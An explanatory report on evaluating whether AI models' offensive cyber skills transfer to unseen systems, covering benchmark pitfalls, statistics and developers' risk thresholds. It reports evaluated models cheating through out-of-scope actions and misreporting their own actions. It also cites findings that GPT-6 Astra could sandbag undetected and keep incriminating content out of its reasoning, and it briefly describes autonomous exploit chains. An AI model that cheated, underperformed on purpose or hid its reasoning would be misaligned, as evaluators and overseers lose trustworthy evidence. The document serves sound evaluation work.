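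Engineers can also make a score too high by adjusting a prompt until the agent solves the test tasks, because some of the improvement will apply only to those tasks. They should adjust the prompt on separate tasks, for the same reason that researchers use a validation set in training. They should also spend similar effort on the familiar and new tasks, and on each model in a comparison.

### Refusals and broken tasks

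Refusals often cluster in particular kinds of task, which makes them easy to mistake for a gap in skill. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI got past these refusals by retrying the tasks. Without the retries, the results would have shown a weakness in reverse engineering that was partly due to refusals.

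Searching for standard refusal phrases will miss a model that agrees to a task and then does it half-heartedly, or declines only the last step, so someone has to read at least some of the transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* did this systematically for 6,390 test runs and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

Even established benchmarks contain broken tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) used only 192 of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench because the other eight wouldn't start. A model that solves 96 challenges scores 50% if the broken ones are excluded and 48% if they count as failures. This difference is small, but if most of the broken tasks belonged to one attack class, the score for that class would change more. Evaluators can catch these problems by running a reference solution in the environment the agent will use, and running it again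 after any change.

### When a failure counts against transfer

A failure is reasonable evidence against transfer when four conditions hold:

1. A person or program has solved the task in the same environment, with the tools available to the model.
2. The transcripts show real attempts, without refusals or faults in the scaffold.
3. More budget had stopped helping.
4. The same model and scaffold solve familiar tasks of similar length and difficulty.

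Evaluators often don't check whether the token budget was large enough. Suppose a model solves 70% of familiar tasks and 30% of new ones with two million tokens per attempt. With 50 million, it solves 75% of the familiar tasks and 72% of the new ones. The skill carried over almost completely, but the model needed more tokens to apply it. If the scores with 50 million tokens were instead 75% and 35%, the budget would explain little of the gap, and poor transfer would be a much more likely explanation.

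A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit or, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, because the evaluation caps turns or time. Results from AISI's ranges show that the conclusion also depends heavily on what evaluators test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau among seven models on AISI's first two ranges. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to go further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

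Even a real limit in a model's ability may be unrelated to the type of attack. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11, then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to manage a long operation. Starting some runs at the next step would help distinguish the two, as it would have on Cooling Tower.

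### Passing without the skill

A model can also reach the goal without showing the skill that the evaluator wants to measure:

- *Hints in the prompt.* The instructions name the type of flaw or suggest where to look, so the model doesn't have to work it out.
- *Unintended shortcuts.* The task has an easier route that its designer overlooked.
- *Weak automatic checks.* The grader accepts something that only resembles a successful attack.
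- *Answers from outside the task.* The model remembers the solution, finds it online or gets it from the test system.

A hint changes what success means, even though using it isn't cheating. A prompt that names the attack class gives away much of the answer if the test is whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar class. Telling the model whether its answer is right can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback helped considerably on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The feedback should matter less when the answer is a long random flag, which the model can't guess.

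*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* checked the transcripts behind its 1,056 recovered flags and found an attack in 72.9% of cases. Another 10.9% were the 115 flags mentioned earlier, which models had worked out by reasoning, without a visible attack. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support. The task had exposed the flag directly in 151 of these, while only 17 involved recall or an outside source. Poor task design was therefore a much bigger problem than contamination, at least among the cases that transcripts can reveal.

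When the researchers counted only flags obtained through a visible attack, the six models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are probably percentage points, since the totals imply an average drop of about 20 points. But this rule is too strict for measuring skill, because it counts a correct derivation as a failure. Giving credit for the 115 derivations reduces the average drop to about 12 points.

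Unsupported flags were far more common on some benchmarks than others, making up 8.6% of recovered flags on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. Suppose an evaluator used CTFTiny for the familiar tasks and Cybench for the new ones, and a model scored 40% on both. Removing unsupported flags at those rates would lower the scores to about 37% and 28%, revealing a nine-point drop from the familiar tasks to the new ones.

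These figures rely on language models to judge whether an attack took place. Security researchers checked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place, but with only 86.7% of the verdicts that none had, so some of the unsupported flags probably came from real attacks that the judges missed.

### Finding invalid passes and reporting them

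Evaluators can catch some weak graders before testing any model. They can run the grader on an agent that does nothing, and on a repaired version of the target where the attack should fail. If either run passes, the grader is faulty. ExploitBench automates the second test by comparing vulnerable and repaired versions.

Other invalid passes show up only in the record of the run. Reviewers find where the flag first appears and check whether an attack on the target led to it. They also compare the agent's actions with the rules and check the test system's logs. There doesn't seem to be an easy substitute for reading the sequence of events. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, a simple keyword detector matched 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries, but also 28.2% of those with a visible attack behind them.

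Models try to break the rules often enough that evaluators need to check transcripts for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested tried to reach the goal through actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, most of which may have gained the model nothing. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to its knowledge no published result includes a successful cheat. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

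AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, and tested that model on known examples to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI found that asking the tested models about their actions was unreliable, because they didn't consistently report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action.

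Evaluators should estimate how many invalid passes their review misses. If a monitor catches 80% of invalid passes and finds eight, there were probably about ten in total. If reviewers would recognise an invalid pass, and they read 60 randomly chosen passes in full and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the passes were invalid.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and setting clear rules, and standardising what agents may use on each benchmark. Its review of Cybench runs found four cases where a model solved a task using answers from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the other nine models. Allowing web access can therefore favour one model over another even when every model has the same access.

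Invalid passes need their own category in the results, because a model that takes a shortcut may or may not have been able to do the task properly. Suppose that in ten runs a model succeeds properly five times, takes a shortcut three times and fails twice. Its score is 80% if the shortcuts count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives five out of seven, or 71%, but this assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well in those three runs as in the rest. The evaluator should report all three counts, fix the loophole if possible, and rerun the task for every model in the comparison.

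### Counting runs, tasks and networks

After removing invalid passes, evaluators still have to decide how many successful runs count as solving a task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in any one run, it will succeed at least once in five runs 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time. A report that requires one success will therefore give much higher figures than one that requires two. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked only if the model succeeds at least twice in five runs, which rules out many lucky solves. A third option is to measure the average share of successful runs. A report should say which measure it uses.

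A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. With few runs, evaluators should use the exact interval, which is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

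With 12 successes in 12, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a perfect result would have a 2.5% chance, which is 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. The other two intervals overlap a great deal. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, they would split them six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time.

These intervals describe repeated runs on the same task or network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy support a success rate of at least 74% on that network, but they count as only one observation for estimating its success rate on new networks. The exact interval for one success in one trial is 2.5% to 100%, so we can infer almost nothing about the next network from statistics alone. Success on each of ten different networks would give an interval of 69–100%, if the ten were a fair sample of the networks the evaluator wanted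 to know about.

The unit evaluators should count depends on the claim they are making. To estimate reliability on one network, they can count runs. To support a claim about new networks of the same kind, they should count networks. For a claim about new attack classes, they should count classes, but few evaluations include enough classes for a narrow confidence interval.

### What related tasks are worth

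Tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand results can contain much less information than the number suggests. When every family has the same number of versions, this formula gives the number of independent tasks that would provide about as much information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number of versions per family, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same family. If *r* is 0, one result doesn't help predict the others in its family, so every task counts separately. If *r* is 1, all the versions in a family pass or fail together, so each family counts as one task.

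Evolve-CTF has 384 tasks in 16 families of 24. If *r* were 0.5, they would be worth only 384 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.5), or about 31, independent tasks. For a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, compared with five for 384 independent tasks. Adding more versions to each family would hardly help, because at that value of *r*, 16 families can never be worth more than 32 independent tasks.

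An evaluator can estimate *r* from the results. When the overall solve rate is 50%, two unrelated tasks give the same result half the time. If two versions from the same family give the same result 75% of the time, *r* is 0.5. The formula also works for repeated runs of one task. With 100 tasks, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, the 500 runs give about as much information as 147 independent runs.

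The formula is for an average over all the tasks. It would overstate the uncertainty when comparing original challenges with renamed versions of them, because differences between families largely cancel out. For this comparison, the evaluator should calculate the change within each family, then estimate the uncertainty from how much those changes vary between families.

AISI deals with repeated runs by resampling. A program draws tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, then draws runs for each chosen task in the same way. It recalculates the result and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the set contains task families, the program should draw whole families first.

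NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, recommends using statistical models to estimate what it calls generalised accuracy, which is roughly how well a language model would do on the wider population of questions that a benchmark represents. These statistical models can also estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. They can't make a set of CTF challenges represent company networks, because the challenges weren't sampled from those networks.

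### A reporting checklist

*Evaluation Cards* examined 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks and found that published results often leave out what readers need to interpret them. Official guidance is still developing; CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In a separate good-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026) notes that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the setup of the test environment.

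A report that makes a claim about transfer should give the following details for both the familiar and the new tasks. If the tasks must stay private, evaluators can publish each task's results under a code name and let another evaluator inspect the tasks and transcripts in confidence.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the model trained on, as far as anyone knows; what changes in the test; what stays the same |
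| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, and whether safeguards were on |
| Tasks | Source, dates, number of tasks and families, and any exclusions with reasons |
| Solvability | Which tasks have a working solution in the test environment, and who or what produced it |
| Starting point | Instructions, hints, passwords and network access |
| Setup | Scaffold version, operating system, tools and internet access |
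| Limits | Tokens, turns, time and money per attempt; number of answers allowed; any feedback on them |
| Elicitation | Effort spent on each model, and the tasks used for adjusting prompts and tools |
| Grading | What counts as success, how partial credit works, and how the evaluator tested the grader |
| Failures | How many runs ended in a refusal, a fault or at a limit, and any retries |
| Invalid passes | The definition, how reviewers looked for them, and their number in a separate column |
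| Results | Solve rates for the model and its comparison, the unit of counting, and scores at several budgets |
| Uncertainty | The interval, how the evaluator calculated it, and whether it applies to runs, tasks, families or networks |

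## Judging how strong the evidence is

A result is strong evidence of transfer if it would be unlikely without transfer. Even a hard, realistic test gives weak evidence if a model that only remembers solutions would pass it about as often as a model whose skills transfer. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how often each kind of model would produce the result.

### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the skill carries over, divided by its probability if the skill doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, uses it like this:

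odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a model's skill carries over to unfamiliar systems. The model could take any of three tests. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Test | Chance of passing with transfer | Chance without | Ratio after a pass | New belief after a pass | New belief after a failure |
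|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 26% | 14% |
| Newer tasks | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 40% | 13% |
| Network without a planted path | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | 87% | 12% |

Passing the public benchmark barely changes the evaluator's belief, because almost any model would pass. Passing on newer tasks doubles the odds, and succeeding without a planted path multiplies them by 20. Failing any one of the three tests roughly halves the odds, so in this example the tests differ mainly in how much a pass raises them.

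The ratio of 20 depends heavily on the 0.03 estimate. If a model without transfer could pass 15% of the time, perhaps through an unnoticed shortcut, the ratio would be only 4 and the new belief would be 57%. An evaluator could estimate this pass rate by testing models known to lack the skill. But even if 30 such models all failed, the true pass rate could be nearly 10%, which would make the ratio about 6.

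A result can be surprising and still be weak evidence of transfer. If a result had a 2% chance with transfer and a 1% chance without, it would be very surprising but would only double the odds of transfer. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but a forecast like that combines doubts about transfer with doubts about how fast models will improve. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year.

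### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

If the model passes all three tests, we can multiply 1.06 by 2 by 20 to get a ratio of about 42, and a belief of 93%, only if the results are independent once we know whether the skill carries over. They usually aren't, because whatever helps a model without transfer pass one test may help it pass another.

Suppose the model compromises two networks without planted paths, but both run the same remote-access software, and the model may have read about a flaw in it. If a model without transfer passed the first network by using that flaw, it has perhaps a 60% chance of passing the second. A model with transfer that passed the first might have an 80% chance. The first pass has a likelihood ratio of 20, but the second has a ratio of only 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.3. The combined ratio is about 27, which raises the evaluator's belief in transfer from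 25% to 90%. Treating the passes as independent would give a ratio of 20 × 20 = 400 and a belief of over 99%.

Evaluators can rarely measure these conditional probabilities, but they can look for shared causes. Two tests are more independent if different people built them and they use different software, graders and scaffolds.

### Grades of evidence for transfer

Real evaluations rarely give enough information to calculate a ratio, so the table gives a rougher grading for each of the three kinds of transfer. The grading assumes that evaluators have already removed invalid passes.

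| Kind of transfer | Grade | Evidence | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen environment | Weak | The model passes public tasks that it may have trained on | It can solve these tasks |
| | Moderate | It passes many private or newly published tasks of a familiar kind | It can probably solve other new tasks like these |
| | Strong | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in several unrelated products | Its skill carries over to software it hasn't seen |
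| Related attack class | Weak | Its scores rise in several classes, but its training is unknown | It has improved in these classes |
| | Moderate | It does well in a class that its developer reports leaving out of training | Some skill probably came from other training |
| | Strong | In repeated experiments, training on one class raises scores in another well above a control's | Practice on the first class helps with the second |
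| New type of task | Weak | It completes a whole attack along a published path | It can carry out this attack |
| | Moderate | It repeatedly compromises one private network with no planted path | It can plan and complete an attack on this network |
| | Strong | After training only on short exercises, it compromises several networks that different teams designed | Its skill carries over from exercises to whole attacks |

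On this scale, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence, while its zero-days in FrontierCyber are strong evidence of transfer to unseen environments. Its success on Zero Energy is moderate evidence of transfer to a new type of task, because the test covers only one network and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on similar networks. Most results from leading commercial models get the lowest grade as evidence of transfer to related attack classes, because developers publish little about training.

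### Grades of evidence against transfer

Failures need the same kind of grading.

| Kind of transfer | Grade | Evidence | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen environment | Weak | The model fails new tasks that may be impossible, or has a small budget | It didn't solve these tasks under these conditions |
| | Moderate | It fails solvable new tasks with an ample budget, but solves familiar ones of similar difficulty | Its skill probably doesn't carry over fully |
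| | Strong | It reliably solves a task, then fails after a trivial change | It relied on details of the original |
| Related attack class | Weak | It scores poorly in one class, and its training is unknown | It is weaker in this class |
| | Moderate | It improves greatly on its predecessor in other classes but not in this one, despite room to improve | Its progress didn't extend to this class |
| | Strong | Training on one class doesn't help with another, although direct training on the second does | Little skill carries over between these classes |
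| New type of task | Weak | It fails to finish one long attack | It didn't complete this attack |
| | Moderate | It fails several long attacks that other models complete with the same budget | It can't reliably complete attacks of this kind |
| | Strong | It can complete each stage separately and can do long non-security tasks, but repeatedly fails at the whole attack | Skill at the stages doesn't carry over to the whole |

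A capable model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

The possibility that a model failed on purpose still weakens failures as evidence. In the example above, failing on the network without a planted path multiplies the odds by 0.41. If there were also a 50% chance that a model able to pass would fail on purpose, the multiplier would be 0.71, making the failure much weaker evidence. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal whether it failed on purpose, since OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its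 reasoning.

### Does recombining known techniques count?

Almost every attack uses some known techniques. Suppose a model reads a password from a configuration file, uses it to enter a server, and exploits a familiar kind of flaw there to gain administrator access. Its training data might have included that whole sequence, or only the three techniques separately, in which case the model combined them in a new way.

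The second case counts as transfer if the stated difference between training and test is the combination, but not as transfer to a new technique. Researchers who claim transfer should specify which of the two they mean, since "novel attack" could describe either.

With 200 techniques to choose from at each of five steps, there are 320 billion possible sequences, too many for any training set to cover. If a model succeeds on many different networks, that is therefore some evidence that it is combining techniques in new ways. The evidence is weaker than the number of sequences suggests, because most of them make no sense. Sensible attacks may follow a few hundred common patterns, which a large training set could well contain.

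Researchers could test directly whether a model can recombine techniques it has learned. Ten techniques, for example, form 45 pairs. The researchers would train the model on tasks that each require one of 30 pairs, which together include all ten techniques. They would test it before training, and again afterwards on new tasks for those 30 pairs and for the other 15. If the trained model solves 70% of the tasks with familiar pairs and 65% of those with new pairs, it can recombine what it knows. If it solves only 20% of the tasks with new pairs, and those tasks are no harder, it has mostly learned particular combinations.

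Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the Astra models did not rely solely on known techniques on Zero Energy, which suggests that they combined known methods with new ones they worked out. A model can learn how to run experiments from its training, just as human researchers learn it from other people, but applying that general method to a new problem is still transfer on any useful definition.

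For immediate risk, it often matters little whether a model has generalised or is repeating known attacks, because unoriginal attacks can still compromise a server. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC that attackers use agents to scan exposed systems and test credentials, and that many attacks still succeed through basic security gaps.

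The source of a model's cyber skill matters for predicting what will happen next. If the skill depends on wide coverage in the training data, defenders can expect the model to struggle against unusual systems, and developers might weaken it by removing security material from training. If the skill comes from general problem-solving, neither assumption is safe. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of better autonomy and programming. That view supports the general problem-solving explanation, but AISI can't verify it without knowing what developers trained on.

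### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them.
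2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI combined automated benchmarks, including its set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, with expert-led tests in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a complete attack: when the browser opened a web page, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

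These two attacks are much better evidence than the perfect score on ExploitBench, because a model that only remembered old exploits would be very unlikely to build either one from unknown flaws. The browser attack also includes the sandbox escape that Irregular's browser challenge left out. The attacks are strong evidence of transfer to unseen software, although the flaws may belong to familiar classes.

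They don't fully establish the first condition. A browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems, and the announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or how much the experts helped. "Expert-led" could mean that experts designed the tests and checked the results, or that they steered the model towards promising code. OpenAI's plain-language summary describes a model working "without a person guiding each step", which allows more help than the condition's "without human intervention". OpenAI doesn't state which of the two conditions Astra met, though its summary is closer to the first.

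Zero Energy, where the models had only a high-level goal, provided evidence on the second condition. CursDeGuvernare reports that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's assessment that they meet the threshold. But AISI published that result three months after OpenAI's decision. The models also started with access to internal services, so it isn't clear that they carried out a complete attack in the sense OpenAI intends.

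OpenAI could justify adding safeguards without being certain that the model was Critical. If treating a Critical model as safe would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, OpenAI should add them whenever the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 10%. The evidence from the browser and operating system seems easily strong enough for that decision, even if it leaves real doubt about whether the "many" requirement is met. Researchers should require stronger evidence before making a claim about how far skills transfer.

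### Do OpenAI and Irregular mean the same by "hardened"?

Irregular found no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reported two on hardened products. Both could be right, because they may have tested different products, allowed different amounts of help or used different standards of hardening.

| Where the term appears | What is known about the protections | What is missing or unclear |
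|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | The browser's sandbox was on | The products and their other settings |
| Irregular's assessment | Irregular contrasts its results with attacks on "fully hardened" targets | What "fully hardened" means; one browser target had its sandbox off |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Experts reviewed the security design, and protective software ran automatically | Staff to respond, and some Windows protections |
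| Meta's first cyber threshold | Examples include full updates and multi-factor authentication | Whether anyone watches the network |

The word "fully" suggests that Irregular's standard is higher, but its article doesn't define the term. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more explicit about its standard, describing a network whose designers had modelled the threats and reviewed the security design.

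Irregular's finding is evidence against the claim that Astra can successfully attack most hardened systems, but either of OpenAI's two successes is enough to prove that it can sometimes do so. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many hardened systems Astra can break into. Irregular's negative result is fairly weak evidence on that question, because some of its targets may have had no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time allowed. The two organisations could learn much more by exchanging targets and running each other's tests with the same version of Astra, the same budget and no human guidance.

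### How other developers treat novelty

The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' cyber thresholds, though companies revise these policies and the current wording may differ. Differences between the thresholds affect which kind of transfer an evaluator has to test.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What has to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | The flaws |
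| Anthropic | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Nothing necessarily; new zero-day chains are one example |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically take over a company-sized network with best-practice protection | Nothing |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | The flaws |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help an unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or help a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets | The strategy, under the second condition only |
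| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Nothing explicitly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or attack hardened targets from a high-level goal | The flaws, or the strategy |

A model that takes over well-protected company networks using only published techniques could meet Meta's first threshold and OpenAI's High threshold, but probably not the second condition for OpenAI's Critical threshold. A finding that the model only recombines known techniques could change OpenAI's decision without affecting Meta's.

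Finding a new flaw also requires less novelty than devising a new strategy, since the flaw may be of a familiar type. So strong evidence that a model's skills transfer to unseen software can be enough to establish that it meets a zero-day threshold, without settling whether it meets a threshold for devising new strategies.

Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds also concern *uplift*, which is how much AI help improves what a person can do. An autonomous test measures uplift only indirectly. A model that succeeds alone might explain its work badly to a novice. It might also supply the one step an expert was missing, even if it can't complete the task by itself.

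### The objection that capability isn't risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that even an accurate capability test doesn't measure risk. A risk assessment identifies a possible harm and estimates how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark helps identify the harm and gives some of the information needed to estimate its frequency. How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them avoid defences. The severity of the harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

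Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models of the time on 100 realistic requests for help, such as asking a model to debug a script without mentioning its malicious purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% of the requests and answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 complied with 99% and answered 52% correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% and answered 33% correctly. Despite the high compliance rates, they judged the risk moderate because chatbots mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

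Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information, illustrates Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI didn't record a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. A different industry count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses closed, so writing emails probably wasn't what limited attackers. This evidence isn't conclusive. Criminals could have used models to replace human writers without sending more emails, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption might be gradual.

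Their central point is right, and it applies to transfer too. A model whose skill carries over to every kind of network causes no harm if attackers can't use it. AISI acknowledged, in a passage Mathur quotes, that an attacker trying to repeat the Astra models' success on a real network would have to get past safeguards, gain initial access and avoid or outpace a security team.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the counterargument that broad capability tests can serve as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is a good reason to choose tests carefully, but developers also have to decide on safeguards before release, when there is no record of misuse to study. A capability test may be the best evidence available then, and a test of transfer is more useful than a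 benchmark score because real targets will differ from the test tasks.

Recent attacks have weakened the suggestion that attackers hardly use these abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that AI-powered attacks have overwhelmed security firms with requests for help, and that some attackers are too busy to collect ransoms. Neither account measures how much of the increase in attacks AI caused or how skilled the agents were, but both show that adoption can change quickly, so an assessment based on low use in 2025 can't be relied on for long.

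### RAND's tests of people and agents

RAND, a US research organisation, has studied both assisted people and autonomous agents. In its earlier study, novices and more technical users attempted CTF challenges with chatbots from August 2025, and had up to eight hours for the harder ones. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The study could have missed a modest effect, but its results fit the argument that a model's abilities don't automatically become a user's.

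In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

The contrast suggests that the user's lack of skill matters much less when an agent can run the commands itself. But the two studies differ in the models and in how they were used, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the change. The second study also didn't measure novices using the agent. RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible for these challenges but would be easy to test.

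One agent also used progress that another model had already made on the target. RAND rightly treats this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that earlier attackers had left compromised. It also complicates measurement, because the later agent didn't have to do the whole task. Evaluators comparing models should reset the target between runs.

RAND's results are stronger evidence about access than about transfer, because every challenge was a CTF and the agents may have trained on many similar ones. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges may be close to saturation, and they call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They add that testing only attackers leaves out the benefits AI may bring to defence.

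### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the results

Peter Haigh assessed Zero Energy for the UK government in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK business networks, but called it unproven that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The first claim requires much less transfer, since it would be true even if a model could break into only one in 100 business networks, a result that would fall far short of the second claim. Combining the test result with the NCSC's knowledge of common security practices is closer to the risk assessment that Lukošiūtė and Swanda want than a solve rate would be.

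According to Help Net Security, Haigh also cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months, which would make abilities comparable to Astra's available in open models during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged his practical advice wasn't new but considered it more urgent.

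The forecast assumes that the lag will stay about the same and that open models will catch up in the abilities that matter on real networks. A model could match Astra on public exercises well before it matched Astra on a network like Zero Energy. Testing new open-weight models on private ranges without planted paths would give the NCSC an earlier and more reliable sign that the forecast was coming true.
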